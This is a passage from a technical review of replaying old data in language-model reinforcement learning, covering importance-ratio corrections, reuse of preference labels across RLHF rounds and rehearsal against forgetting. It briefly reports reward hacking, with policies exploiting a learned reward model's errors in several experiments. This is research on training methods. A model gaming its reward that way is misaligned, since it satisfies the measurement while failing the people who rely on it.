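Li and colleagues, in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, apply a probability test to each token of a stale response. The method, Selective Importance Sampling (SIS), works as follows:

1. It computes the token's importance ratio.
2. Among the ten tokens that the old policy considered most likely at that point, it finds the largest ratio, M.
3. It accepts the token with a probability equal to its own ratio divided by M.
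4. It sets the ratio of an accepted token to 1. A rejected token keeps its ratio, usually with clipping.

The test is a form of rejection sampling, a standard way to turn samples from one distribution into samples from another. In the earlier example, the old policy gave A and B half the time each, while the current policy gives A 90% of the time. The ratios for A and B are 1.8 and 0.2, so M is 1.8. SIS accepts every copy of A and one in nine copies of B, which leaves them in the current policy's proportion of 90:10.

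But SIS also trains on the rejected copies of B, weighted by their ratio of 0.2. With these included, A and B influence the update about 78:22. That is closer to the correct 90:10 than the uncorrected 50:50, but still biased. Li and colleagues claim that giving accepted tokens a weight of 1 introduces no bias, but this would be true of the whole update only if SIS discarded the rejected tokens.

Even so, the method worked well on tasks with automatically checked answers. It raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests with each of three algorithms:

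| Policy | GRPO | DAPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.1% → 52.6% | 51.2% → 55.1% | 52.4% → 53.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 51.3% → 57.7% | 53.3% → 58.1% | 53.2% → 56.1% |

On six question sets where the policy could use a search engine, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 points. The test added about 1% to the time per training step.

Some of this improvement probably comes from tokens that would give no gradient under PPO's usual clipping. Token A, with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.8, is one of them. SIS accepts it and sets its ratio to 1, which restores its gradient. CISPO, another method in the comparison, caps large ratios but keeps the gradient. It has no acceptance test, yet it reached 54.4% accuracy on the smaller model. That is within a point of the best SIS result, and changing the number of candidate tokens in SIS shifted accuracy by about as much.

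Setting every ratio to 1 removes all the noise that the ratios cause, but also the correction for stale data. On the smaller model, this scored 47.3%, compared with 48.1% for uncapped ratios, 49.1% for GRPO's clipped ratios and 51.8% for SIS without any clipping. Low noise alone was therefore not enough, although the first three results are close together.

### When the policy already gives the answer

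A stored success can also be too likely. Suppose a prompt has one right and one wrong answer, and the policy gives the right one with probability π. A small update that raises the right answer widens the gap between the two scores by an amount proportional to 1 − π. The effect of that gap on the probability is proportional to π(1 − π). The probability of the right answer therefore rises in proportion to

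$$\pi(1-\pi)^2,$$

which is largest when π is one third. At 90%, replaying the success changes the policy about as little as at 1%, and about a sixteenth as much as at one third. A rule that always picks the most likely successes would pick the ones with the least left to teach.

WPO partly avoids this problem because it keeps DPO's weight, which shrinks as the policy learns a pair. In the earlier calculation, the pair of typical responses had a weight of 0.78. If the policy has already learned that pair, with a margin of +4, its combined weight is about 0.014, compared with about 0.09 for the other model's pair at a margin of 0.

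A response the model is likely to give can also be poor. When Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral with WPO on pairs of its own responses, it did slightly worse than with pairs from other models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better with its own responses. The researchers attribute the difference to the quality of the starting models, since Mistral's responses were often not worth imitating. For both models, a mixture that included GPT-4-turbo's responses gave the best results.

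There is less evidence on whether favouring likely responses makes a policy's output narrower. Li and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model lost nearly all variety in its responses under ordinary DAPO, and SIS prevented part of that loss by treating some tokens as on-policy. But SIS doesn't choose which responses to replay, and much of the trouble in that run came from mismatched software rather than stale data.

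A method that repeatedly raises the probability of the most likely successes would be a harder test of whether the policy keeps its other good answers. ExGRPO comes close, because it replays the stored success with the lowest entropy under the current policy. AlpacaEval's win rates would not reveal the loss of those answers, since the benchmark compares only one response per prompt, and a policy with one good answer left for each prompt could still score well.

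## When should old preference labels be kept?

Old preference labels usually help a reward model, because it has to score many kinds of response. They help less when a policy trains on them directly, because the policy mostly needs feedback on its current responses. In the most careful test, a reward model trained on labels from every round of RLHF beat one trained only on the latest round, though much of the advantage probably came from having more labels. Stored reward scores don't last as long as labels, because they go out of date whenever the developer retrains the reward model.

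### One label, two uses

Suppose that in the first round of feedback, labellers chose the apology for the late assignment over the advice to say "I was busy". By the third round, the policy has stopped giving that advice, and every new pair compares two polite apologies. Training the policy on the old pair with DPO would change little, because DPO gives almost no weight to pairs the policy has already learned.

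The old pair can still matter for a reward model. If the developer trains a new reward model from scratch on only third-round pairs, it never sees the bad advice, so nothing in the training lowers that advice's score. The policy samples its responses at random and will occasionally give the advice again. If the new reward model happens to score it highly, training the policy on that score will bring the mistake back.

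Old labels may also be worth dropping because a small reward model can't fit everything, so training it to be accurate on responses the policy no longer writes may make it less accurate on those it does write. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

### Four rounds of feedback

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on AlpacaFarm's instructions. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on these labels, then used PPO to train a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps.

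They compared three ways of carrying labels from round to round. By the fourth round, the reward models had these pairs to train on:

| Method | Pairs from earlier rounds | Pairs from the newest round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Equal-sized sample | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Everything | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

In this comparison, the policy restarted from its supervised starting point every round, and each new reward model started from the same checkpoint. Most results come from eight runs, but those for the newest-only method come from four.

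All three methods did much better than a single round. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved beyond a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive for every method. Keeping all the preference labels gave the highest gold scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200, and was already ahead in the second round.

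Wolf and colleagues call the advantage of combining all the data dramatic, but the sharpest contrast in their overview is with runs that handled labels differently and also carried the policy over from round to round. When the methods differed only in how they handled labels, the other two showed similar trends and came fairly close to combining all the data.

The equal-sized sample replaced three-quarters of the new labels with old ones, yet the reward model trained on it did slightly better than the one trained on the newest labels alone. So old labels were about as useful as new ones for training the reward model, and most of the benefit of combining old and new labels probably came from having four times as many labels. The researchers also attribute the benefit to the larger dataset, which meant more training too, because every reward model made five passes over its data.

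A further test would compare 4,000 labels from all rounds with 4,000 from the newest policy. The new labels might well do better, but the test would require collecting 3,000 more of them in the final round, whereas the old ones have already been paid for. Keeping the old labels increases reward-model training time in proportion to the number of rounds.

Resetting the policy to its starting point each round probably made the old labels more useful. The policy began every round by writing the same kinds of responses as in the first, so the reward model had to score those correctly as well as the kinds that appeared later. A developer who continues from the latest policy instead may need fewer old labels.

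Continuing from the latest policy also caused problems, however, when the reward model was trained on the equal-sized sample. The policy exploited the reward model's errors in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Better labels improve the reward model, but they can't easily restore a policy that has already lost most of the variety in its responses.

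Most methods improved less after three rounds. By then the learned reward model agreed much more closely with the gold model, which left fewer errors for another round to correct. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every method.

The researchers also tried keeping old reward models instead of old labels, combining the models by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these matched training on all the labels. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close by the fourth round, but both methods require running every old reward model on every new response.

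### How quickly to discount old pairs

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, tested settings between keeping every label and keeping only the newest, using pairs of language models that work together. In the summarisation task, one model wrote a short summary and the other a detailed one. In the coding task, one wrote a helper function and the other the main program. The remaining tasks were calling software functions and planning a trip.

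Hand-written scoring rules generated the preferences, without human labelers. The rules for code included running tests. The rules for summaries rewarded features such as length ratio, shared vocabulary and transition words, none of which measures whether a summary is accurate.

In each of four iterations, the researchers collected 20 preference pairs and kept the four whose winning response scored highest. They then either trained a reward model on the stored pairs and used it for reinforcement learning, or trained the policies directly with a version of DPO. They discounted older pairs by a factor λ, so that all iterations counted equally at λ = 1 and only the current one counted at λ = 0.

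The researchers settled on λ = 0.8 for training through a reward model and λ = 0.2 for direct training. If each new iteration multiplies an older pair's weight by λ, older pairs make up about 66% of the training data in the fourth iteration at λ = 0.8 and about 20% at λ = 0.2.

The next table compares these settings with two alternatives that use the same number of pairs. One adds new pairs to the buffer without discounting the old, and the other collects all the pairs before training begins. The results are averages over five runs, and higher is better:

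| Training | Pairs | Summaries | Code | Function calls | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through a reward model | Discounted, λ = 0.8 | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Through a reward model | Not discounted | 76.0 | 59.7 | 14.8 | 69.8 |
| Through a reward model | All collected before training | 70.9 | 46.4 | 7.5 | 63.6 |
| Direct | Discounted, λ = 0.2 | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| Direct | Not discounted | 88.7 | 58.5 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
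| Direct | All collected before training | 87.1 | 23.0 | 3.1 | 46.8 |

Across a wider range of settings, the best λ for training through a reward model was above 0.5 in all four tasks. For direct training, it was between 0 and 0.2 in most tasks. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that a reward model needs varied examples, while direct training benefits more from a high concentration of good ones.

Travel planning is the clearest exception. Direct training did best there with pairs collected before training, and older pairs worked better than recent ones. The researchers explain that the policies collapsed partway through training, so the earlier pairs contained better plans. All three versions of direct training scored far below the untrained models, which scored 66.2.

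Summarisation is a milder exception. The age of the preference pairs made little difference when policies trained only on pairs from a fixed number of iterations earlier, because the policies learned the task quickly and even early pairs were good. In coding and function calling, older pairs gave worse results with both kinds of training.

The difference between the two kinds of training is plausible, but the evidence for discounting heavily in direct training is weak. In the table, heavy discounting beats no discounting by only 0.3 points for code and function calls. The coding test had 16 problems, so one problem is worth more than 6 points in a single run. The effect of age is also hard to separate from the effect of quality, because the policies usually wrote better responses as training went on. And the buffer kept the best pairs according to the true scoring rule, which a developer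 working with human feedback doesn't have.

Even the reward models did 0.7 to 10.3 points better with a mild discount than with none. This doesn't contradict the AlpacaFarm result, because Wolf and colleagues didn't try a discount. They also trained their reward models on thousands of pairs, compared with 16 here, so a few poor early pairs would have mattered less.

### Mixing old pairs with self-labelled ones

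Some methods avoid paying for new labels by having the policy label its own responses. These new labels may be less reliable, which changes the case for keeping old ones.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, developed a method of this kind called DICE. It begins with a policy that has already trained with DPO and relies on the fact that such a policy also defines a reward. In round t, the score of a response y is

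$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}-\alpha\,|y|.$$

The first term is high if the last round of training made the response more probable. The second subtracts a penalty for its length |y|, because the first term alone favours long responses. Each round then works as follows:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The formula scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a new preference pair. The method sets α so that the preferred and rejected responses have about the same average length.
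3. The new pairs go into a dataset with pairs from the original DPO training. A share γ of the dataset comes from the original pairs.
4. The policy trains on the mixture with DPO, using a copy of itself from the start of the round as the reference.

Chen and colleagues call the original pairs human preference data, but the pairs come from UltraFeedback, an AI-labelled dataset. The experiment therefore mixes labels from stronger models with labels from the policy itself.

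The researchers trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, for two rounds with original labels making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the data. The 50% share worked best, raising the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7% to 19.0% after one round and 20.7% after two.

Training on only the original pairs gave a win rate of 13.4% after one round and 4.6% after two, well below the policy's starting point. Repeating old pairs was less harmful for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, whose win rate rose from 18.2% to 22.3% after one round and 22.5% after two. DICE raised its win rate to 27.6%.

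The other extreme, with no original pairs at all, did nearly as well as the even mixture in Zephyr's first round. How much the old pairs added depended on the length penalty:

| Length penalty | New pairs only | Half original pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 15.9% |
| The value DICE chose | 18.9% | 19.0% |
| Twice that value | 14.4% | 14.9% |

The original pairs added 2.6 points when the new labels had a strong bias towards long responses, but only about 0.1 when the penalty had removed most of that bias. This fits the idea that old labels are most useful when the new ones are bad. Without the penalty, though, responses were just as long with the original pairs as without them, so the pairs did not correct the bias itself.

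Self-made labels can be fairly good. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses, DICE's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's choice 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same original data. But it still disagreed on about three pairs in ten, and Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

### Reweighting labels as the policy moves

Another way to save labels is to keep using the original ones but change how much each counts. Ackermann and colleagues, who objected to the weights in WPO, designed Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM) for this purpose. It gives each pair in the reward model's training loss the weight

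$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the starting policy that wrote both responses. If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting policy to write each response, the pair has a weight of 4. The probability that a person prefers one response to the other doesn't appear, because it is the same whichever policy wrote them.

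Reweighting shifts the reward model's accuracy towards the responses that the current policy tends to write. Without weights, a real reward model, which can't reproduce human preferences perfectly, fits the starting policy's responses best. The weights would be unnecessary if the model could reproduce those preferences perfectly and had enough labels.

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, so OCRM retrains it after every 100,000 training samples. After each retraining, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its latest version instead of its starting point, because the reweighted reward model should be most accurate near that version.

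Ackermann and colleagues tested OCRM with the same tasks, gold reward model and reference answers as in their comparison of WPO with DPO. The win rates were:

| Task | Policy | Ordinary training | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summarisation | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summarisation | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summarisation | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
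| Chatbot | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The 6.9-billion-parameter policy was trained with GRPO, and the others with PPO. Only the first row averages several runs. Another summarisation test used GPT-4.1 nano instead of the gold reward model, and the win rate was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4% with OCRM.

These are large gains from labels the developer already has, but the reweighting may account for only a small part of them. In a set of single runs with the smallest policy, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. PPO with the original reward model and only the new KL penalty reached 67.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement. Relaxing PPO's usual penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

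In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raised each ratio to a tiny power, which made the weights nearly equal. Retraining the reward model at the same points with exactly equal weights would show how much the reweighting matters. The best evidence for reweighting comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a tiny reward model, where the researchers used the full weights. Ordinary training stalled, while the corrected version came close to the best possible policy in three stages.

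Reweighting also can't help the reward model recognise a kind of mistake that no stored pair contains. An advantage of the repeated feedback in Wolf and colleagues' experiment is that fresh labels can help it do so.

### When stored scores expire

A preference label becomes outdated only if the standard for judging responses changes, for example because the developer gives labellers new instructions, but a stored reward score can become outdated whenever the developer retrains the reward model.

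Suppose the buffer holds an apology that the old reward model scored at 1.8. The new reward model's scores run about 2 points lower, and it would give the same apology −0.2. The policy now writes a better answer, which the new model scores at 0.3. If the developer uses the average of 1.8 and 0.3, which is 1.05, as the baseline, the apology gets an advantage of +0.75 and the better answer gets −0.75, so the update favours the worse answer. Scoring both with the new model gives advantages of −0.25 for the apology and +0.25 for the better answer.

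Rescaling can fix part of the problem. Before comparing reward models, Wolf and colleagues convert each model's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes differences in zero point and scale. But developers usually retrain a reward model because it ranked some responses wrongly, and rescaling doesn't change rankings. If the old model overrated flattering emails, the stored scores will still favor flattery after the new model no longer does.

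The most complete way to update old scores is to run the new reward model on every stored response and replace each score. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a method for training simulated robots from preferences, relabels the entire replay buffer this way each time the reward model changes. For a language model, relabelling takes much less compute than generating new responses, because a reward model can process a finished text in one pass instead of token by token.

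The developer must also recompute the advantages and, in PPO, deal with a value model that has learned to predict the old scores. Ackermann and colleagues reset the value model whenever they changed the reward model. They got better results when they retrained the reward model less often, and suspect this was because the value model's predictions were inaccurate just after each reset.

Relabelling old rollouts corrects their rewards but not their importance ratios, so the rollouts remain off-policy. It also depends on the new reward model scoring old responses accurately. A reward model trained only on the newest pairs may score them unreliably, which gives developers who plan to replay old rollouts another reason to keep old preference labels.

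The same caution applies to model-generated labels. DICE labels pairs with a formula that changes with the policy, and each round it replaces the previous round's self-labelled pairs with new ones. It carries forward only the original pairs, whose labels don't depend on the policy being trained.

### What developers have reported

In 2023 and 2024, several developers described how they used data from earlier rounds. Their reports are now dated, and none isolates the effect of these choices, which the experiments above try to do.

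Meta collected human preferences for Llama 2 in weekly batches. According to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), reward models quickly lose accuracy without examples from the newest policy, so Meta gathered new comparisons before each round of training. It also fine-tuned the policy on its own highest-scoring responses. At first it used only responses from the previous version, but the third version was worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions and reported a considerable improvement, without giving figures.

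*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training the reward model on all the preference data available in each round, while DPO used mainly the most recent batches. The multi-agent experiments later favoured the same division, and Meta gave a similar reason for it, which was that recent pairs are closer to the policy's outputs.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used far less old data for its reward model than Wolf and colleagues, whose combined dataset was three-quarters old labels by the fourth round. It trained a policy with GRPO on mathematics problems against a learned reward model. The iterative version updated the reward model with new data from the policy and mixed in 10% of earlier data. One likely reason for the difference is that *DeepSeekMath* continued training the existing reward model, which had already learned from the earlier data, whereas Wolf and colleagues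 started a new one each time.

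## Can replay stop a model from forgetting?

Replaying even a small amount of data from earlier tasks reduces forgetting when a model learns one task after another. The evidence is weaker for RLHF, where replay improved results much less in its main test than a change to the reward model did. Training on fresh responses also seems to limit forgetting, but the supporting experiments used automatic checkers and compared this training with imitating stored responses, so they don't show whether adding replay would reduce forgetting further.

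### A second loss for old material

Most of the replay methods so far try to teach a policy more about the task it is learning, as ExGRPO does by replaying early successes. Developers also replay old data to protect abilities unrelated to the current task, because training a model on something new can make it worse at what it could do before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

This is why OpenAI mixed updates on pretraining text into InstructGPT's PPO training in 2022, after scores fell on public tests including reading comprehension and translation. Leaving out details of scaling, the combined loss is

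$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the PPO loss on fresh responses, including the KL penalty. The second is a supervised loss on the old material, $\mathcal D_{\mathrm{old}}$, which falls as the policy makes that material more probable. (Pretraining text has no prompt x.) The constant γ sets the weight of this second term.

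Staleness matters less here than in rollout replay because the second term has no importance ratio, advantage or baseline that could go out of date. The old text is the target, so it only needs to still be worth imitating.

### What the KL penalty misses

A second safeguard can still be useful alongside the KL penalty, because the penalty is an average over responses to the training prompts. If none of those prompts involves translation, the penalty does not directly limit how badly the policy translates.

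The penalty also does little to protect answers that the policy has stopped giving. Suppose the reference policy answers a question in two equally good ways, A and B, half the time each, and training makes B rare:

| Probability of B | KL penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | Divergence that rehearsal reduces, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
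| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |

The KL penalty averages over the policy's current answers, which are hardly ever B, so in this example it cannot exceed 0.69. Training on the reference policy's old answers reduces the KL divergence in the other direction, which grows without limit as B disappears because half of the old answers are B.

Ouyang and colleagues found that mixing in pretraining text reduced the drop in scores and lowered the reward only slightly. A much stronger KL penalty lowered the reward more and still didn't fully restore the scores.

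### Rehearsing the policy's best answers

The old material doesn't have to be pretraining text. Peng, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing RLHF Through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, used answers that the policy had written itself before PPO training began. Selective Rehearsal works like this:

1. The initial policy answers the PPO training prompts.
2. A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups similar prompts. Algebra problems might form one cluster and requests for CVs another.
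3. Within each cluster, the method keeps the answers with the highest scores, so the selection covers many skills.
4. PPO trains on fresh responses as usual, with the supervised loss on the selected answers added at a weight of γ = 0.01.

The researchers at Tencent tested this together with a new reward model. Their ordinary reward model scored tasks such as coding and question answering in very different ranges, and they feared that the policy would apply the style of a high-scoring task to the others. Their Advantage Model estimates how far a response exceeds the expected reward for its prompt, and an extra loss discourages extreme scores.

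They trained a 176-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps against these learned reward models. GPT-4 then compared its answers with those of the supervised model it had started from. The "forget set" contained 1,704 examples of the kind the supervised model had already learned to answer well:

| Training | Main test, wins | Main test, losses | Forget set, wins | Forget set, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
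| PPO, ordinary reward model | 12.7% | 12.6% | 16.9% | 29.3% |
| PPO, Advantage Model | 14.9% | 10.4% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| PPO, Advantage Model and rehearsal | 15.8% | 9.8% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

Most of the full method's large gain over plain PPO came from the Advantage Model, which removed nearly all of the damage without rehearsal. Adding rehearsal produced about ten more wins and eight fewer losses on the forget set, which could easily be chance. The results also suggest that much of the apparent forgetting was reward hacking, since a policy that answers ordinary questions in the wrong style loses comparisons even if it still knows the answers.

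Peng and colleagues don't report a run that combines rehearsal with the ordinary reward model, where there was far more damage to prevent. They also don't compare their selection with a random one, although changing the number of clusters made little difference to the reward. Their rehearsal set came entirely from the PPO prompts. This made the comparison fair, but the set could not protect any skill that those prompts didn't require.

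### Sorting responses to learn from or hold on to

Sometimes a developer has no old data to replay. *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) introduces Continual Proximal Policy Optimization for this case. The policy learns from one set of human preferences and then another, when the data from the first set are no longer available. Instead of replaying old data, CPPO selects some of the policy's current rollouts to change the policy and others to keep it from changing.

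For each token of a rollout, CPPO maximises

$$a\,L_{\mathrm{clip}}-b\,\big(\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\mathrm{prev}}\big)^2,$$

where $L_{\mathrm{clip}}$ is PPO's clipped objective and $\pi_{\mathrm{prev}}$ is the policy from the end of the previous task. (The loss for PPO's value model comes on top.) The learning weight a and the retention weight b depend on whether the rollout's probability and reward are unusually high or low for the batch, meaning at least k standard deviations from the mean.

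Take k = 1 and a batch in which the probability averages 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the reward averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With these invented numbers, five answers to the student's email would get the following weights:

| Answer | Probability | Reward | CPPO's name for it | Learning weight | Retention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology with a new deadline | 0.55 | 1.75 | High performance | 1.5 | 1.5 |
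| "I was busy" | 0.55 | 0.25 | Overfitting | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Apology with a draft attached | 0.25 | 1.75 | High variance | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Garbled apology | 0.25 | 0.25 | Noisy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bare apology | 0.45 | 1.25 | Normal | 1 | 1 |

(The formulas printed for the high-variance type would move both weights the wrong way, so that row follows the rule as the paper describes it in words.)

As in the earlier three-answer example, CPPO learns more from a bad answer the policy often gives and little from one it rarely gives.

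Zhang and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 policy to summarise Reddit posts, first about relationships and then about 28 other topics. A model trained on human preferences supplied the rewards, and a larger preference model scored the summaries. After both tasks, the version of CPPO that fits its weights to each batch scored 3.21, compared with 2.61 for PPO and 2.67 for retraining on all the data. On the relationship posts, PPO's score fell by 0.08 during the second task, while CPPO's rose by 0.16.

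Most of CPPO's lead has little to do with forgetting, though. CPPO was already 0.55 points ahead after the first task, before there was anything to forget, and 0.60 ahead at the end. Both tasks were summarisation, so even plain PPO forgot very little. When the researchers gave every rollout the same retention weight, the policy scored below plain PPO on both tasks, which suggests that trying to retain everything interferes with learning.

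### One set of preferences after another

A developer who does have some old preference data can replay it, but DPO is awkward for this purpose because each replay pushes an old pair further apart. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *COPR*, gave the old responses fixed targets instead. Among the stored responses to a prompt, each should have a share of the probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{prev}}(y\mid x)\,e^{A(y)/\beta},$$

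where A depends only on the response's place in the human ranking. For a pair, A is +0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse one. If the previous policy found them equally likely and β is 1, the target shares are 73% and 27%. Replaying the pair again doesn't move the target, and if the policy overshoots, the loss pulls it back.

A revised version, also called *COPR* (2024), adjusts how strongly the old targets count. Before a new task begins, it measures how far the policy is from the targets of each earlier task. During training, it raises the weight on a task's stored data if the policy drifts further from that task's targets and lowers the weight if the policy moves closer.

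The researchers trained Llama-7B on helpful and harmless answers, then on summaries, then on positive film reviews, storing 5% of the data from each finished task. Separate scoring models rated the results on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Average score after all three tasks | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| COPR | 0.774 | −0.029 |
| COPR without old data | 0.700 | −0.054 |
| COPR with ordinary replay in place of the adjustable weight | 0.755 | −0.031 |
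| DPO with replay | 0.758 | −0.024 |

Replay mattered more than the adjustable weight, since ordinary replay alone recovered about three-quarters of the difference between the first two rows. Storing only 1% of the old data was enough for COPR to average 0.764. COPR beat DPO with replay because it learned the tasks better initially, although it forgot slightly more.

Like the InstructGPT comparisons, the data for the first two tasks contained human preferences, so this is fairly direct evidence for preference-tuned text models. But the tasks changed and the preferences didn't contradict one another. If a developer tells labellers to stop rewarding long apologies, replaying the old pairs would preserve exactly the preference that the developer wants to remove. (DICE's mixing of old and new pairs has another purpose, to make up for unreliable new labels.)

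### When DPO destroyed the old ability

In the COPR experiment, a model without replay got worse at its earlier tasks. *EMPDPO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a complete breakdown in a speech model trained with DPO to stress a chosen word in a sentence. An automatic emphasis detector labelled 5,171 pairs of recordings that the model had generated. After about 2,000 steps of training on these pairs alone, the model's errors on both the preferred and the rejected recordings rose sharply, and it could no longer produce intelligible speech.

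They suspect this happened because DPO constrains only the difference between the two recordings. The same is true of DPO for text. If the preferred response becomes ten times less probable and the rejected one a hundred times less, the gap m(y_w) − m(y_l) grows by about 2.3 and the loss falls, even though the policy is now less likely to produce either response.

Adding the model's original training loss on other recordings prevented the breakdown. The researchers compared two sources for those recordings, real speech from the earlier training stage and the preferred recordings from the pairs:

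| Training | Gain in emphasis | Loudness | Predicted speech quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.069 | −19.7 | 4.42 |
| DPO, replaying preferred recordings | 0.136 | −14.0 | 3.74 |
| DPO, replaying real speech | 0.136 | −19.6 | 4.34 |

Both sources doubled the emphasis, but replaying the preferred recordings also made the speech 5.7 decibels louder and lowered its predicted quality. This is probably because the recordings the detector marked as preferred tended to be louder, and the model imitated them. Some DPO methods for text, such as LoRR, add a similar imitation loss on preferred responses. If labellers favour long answers, that loss could make a text policy wordier. Replaying text from outside the preference data might avoid this.

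The collapse itself may not carry over to text. The speech model works by removing noise from a signal, and its errors can grow without limit. A text policy's probabilities add up to 1, so when the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, other text becomes more likely, and that text may still be readable.

### A benefit for the new task

Replay normally involves a compromise, because every update on old material could have been used for the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that replay can also improve performance on the new task. They pretrained 150-million-parameter models on general web text, then fine-tuned them on just 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction-following examples. In some runs, they mixed more web text into the fine-tuning while keeping the total amount of training the same.

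The best mixture of replayed and new data always beat fine-tuning on the new data alone. Without replay, the models would have needed 1.87 times as many instruction-following examples, 1.49 times as much mathematics data or 1.09 times as much code data to do as well. The benefit depended on how unfamiliar the new data was. When the researchers moved three-quarters of the new data into pretraining, replay during fine-tuning no longer helped.

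Kotha and Liang offer two possible explanations. Replay slightly reduces an instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and it may keep the model from overfitting to a small dataset. They also tried replay on 8-billion-parameter Llama models, without access to Meta's pretraining data. Replaying general instruction data improved accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5%, and replaying a public imitation of pretraining text improved answers to questions in Basque by up to 2%.

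These results all come from supervised training on fixed examples. Preference datasets are often small too, so DPO might benefit in the same way, but nobody has shown that here. A benefit for PPO is more doubtful because PPO keeps generating new responses, so it is probably less likely to overfit to a handful of examples.

### Do fresh responses make rehearsal unnecessary?

Some recent work suggests that a policy forgets little as long as it learns from its own current responses. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks (instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles), then tested them on the other two, as well as on mathematics and safety. They compared GRPO, using an automatic checker, with supervised training on correct answers written either by a larger model or by the policy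 itself before training.

GRPO improved the target task without noticeable losses elsewhere, while both kinds of imitation caused much more forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty changed little, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions, so the penalty wasn't the main reason GRPO caused less forgetting. Training on the policy's own early answers was not enough to prevent forgetting, because those answers soon became off-policy. Imitation caused substantially less forgetting when the policy generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Staleness therefore does affect forgetting when the model learns the new task from the stale data.

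This seems to contradict the example with answers A and B, in which the kind of divergence that reinforcement learning minimises lets the policy drop B with almost no penalty. The researchers studied this with simple bell curves, one standing for old knowledge and one for the new task. A policy with one curve forgot slightly more with reinforcement learning, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old knowledge against 0.64 with imitation. When the policy had two curves, reinforcement learning could shift one to the new task and leave the other nearly untouched, while imitation still drew probability away from the old curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Language models are presumably closer to the second case because they have many separate abilities.

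*RL's Razor* (2025) also attributes reinforcement learning's reduced forgetting to on-policy training rather than to learning from negative examples. It recommends keeping the KL divergence from the original model small.

Flawed learned rewards may explain why RLHF still causes forgetting. InstructGPT and Peng and colleagues' plain PPO run both trained on fresh responses, and both lost some of the model's earlier abilities. Optimizing a flawed reward can move a policy far from its starting point even if all its data are fresh. A checker gives the policy fewer false rewards to exploit. No experiment here compares forgetting under learned rewards and checkers at the same KL divergence.

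*Retaining by Doing* compares reinforcement learning with imitation and shows that fresh responses are the safer way to learn a new task. This doesn't mean that adding rehearsal to reinforcement learning would be useless, and the InstructGPT result suggests it can help, at least with learned rewards.

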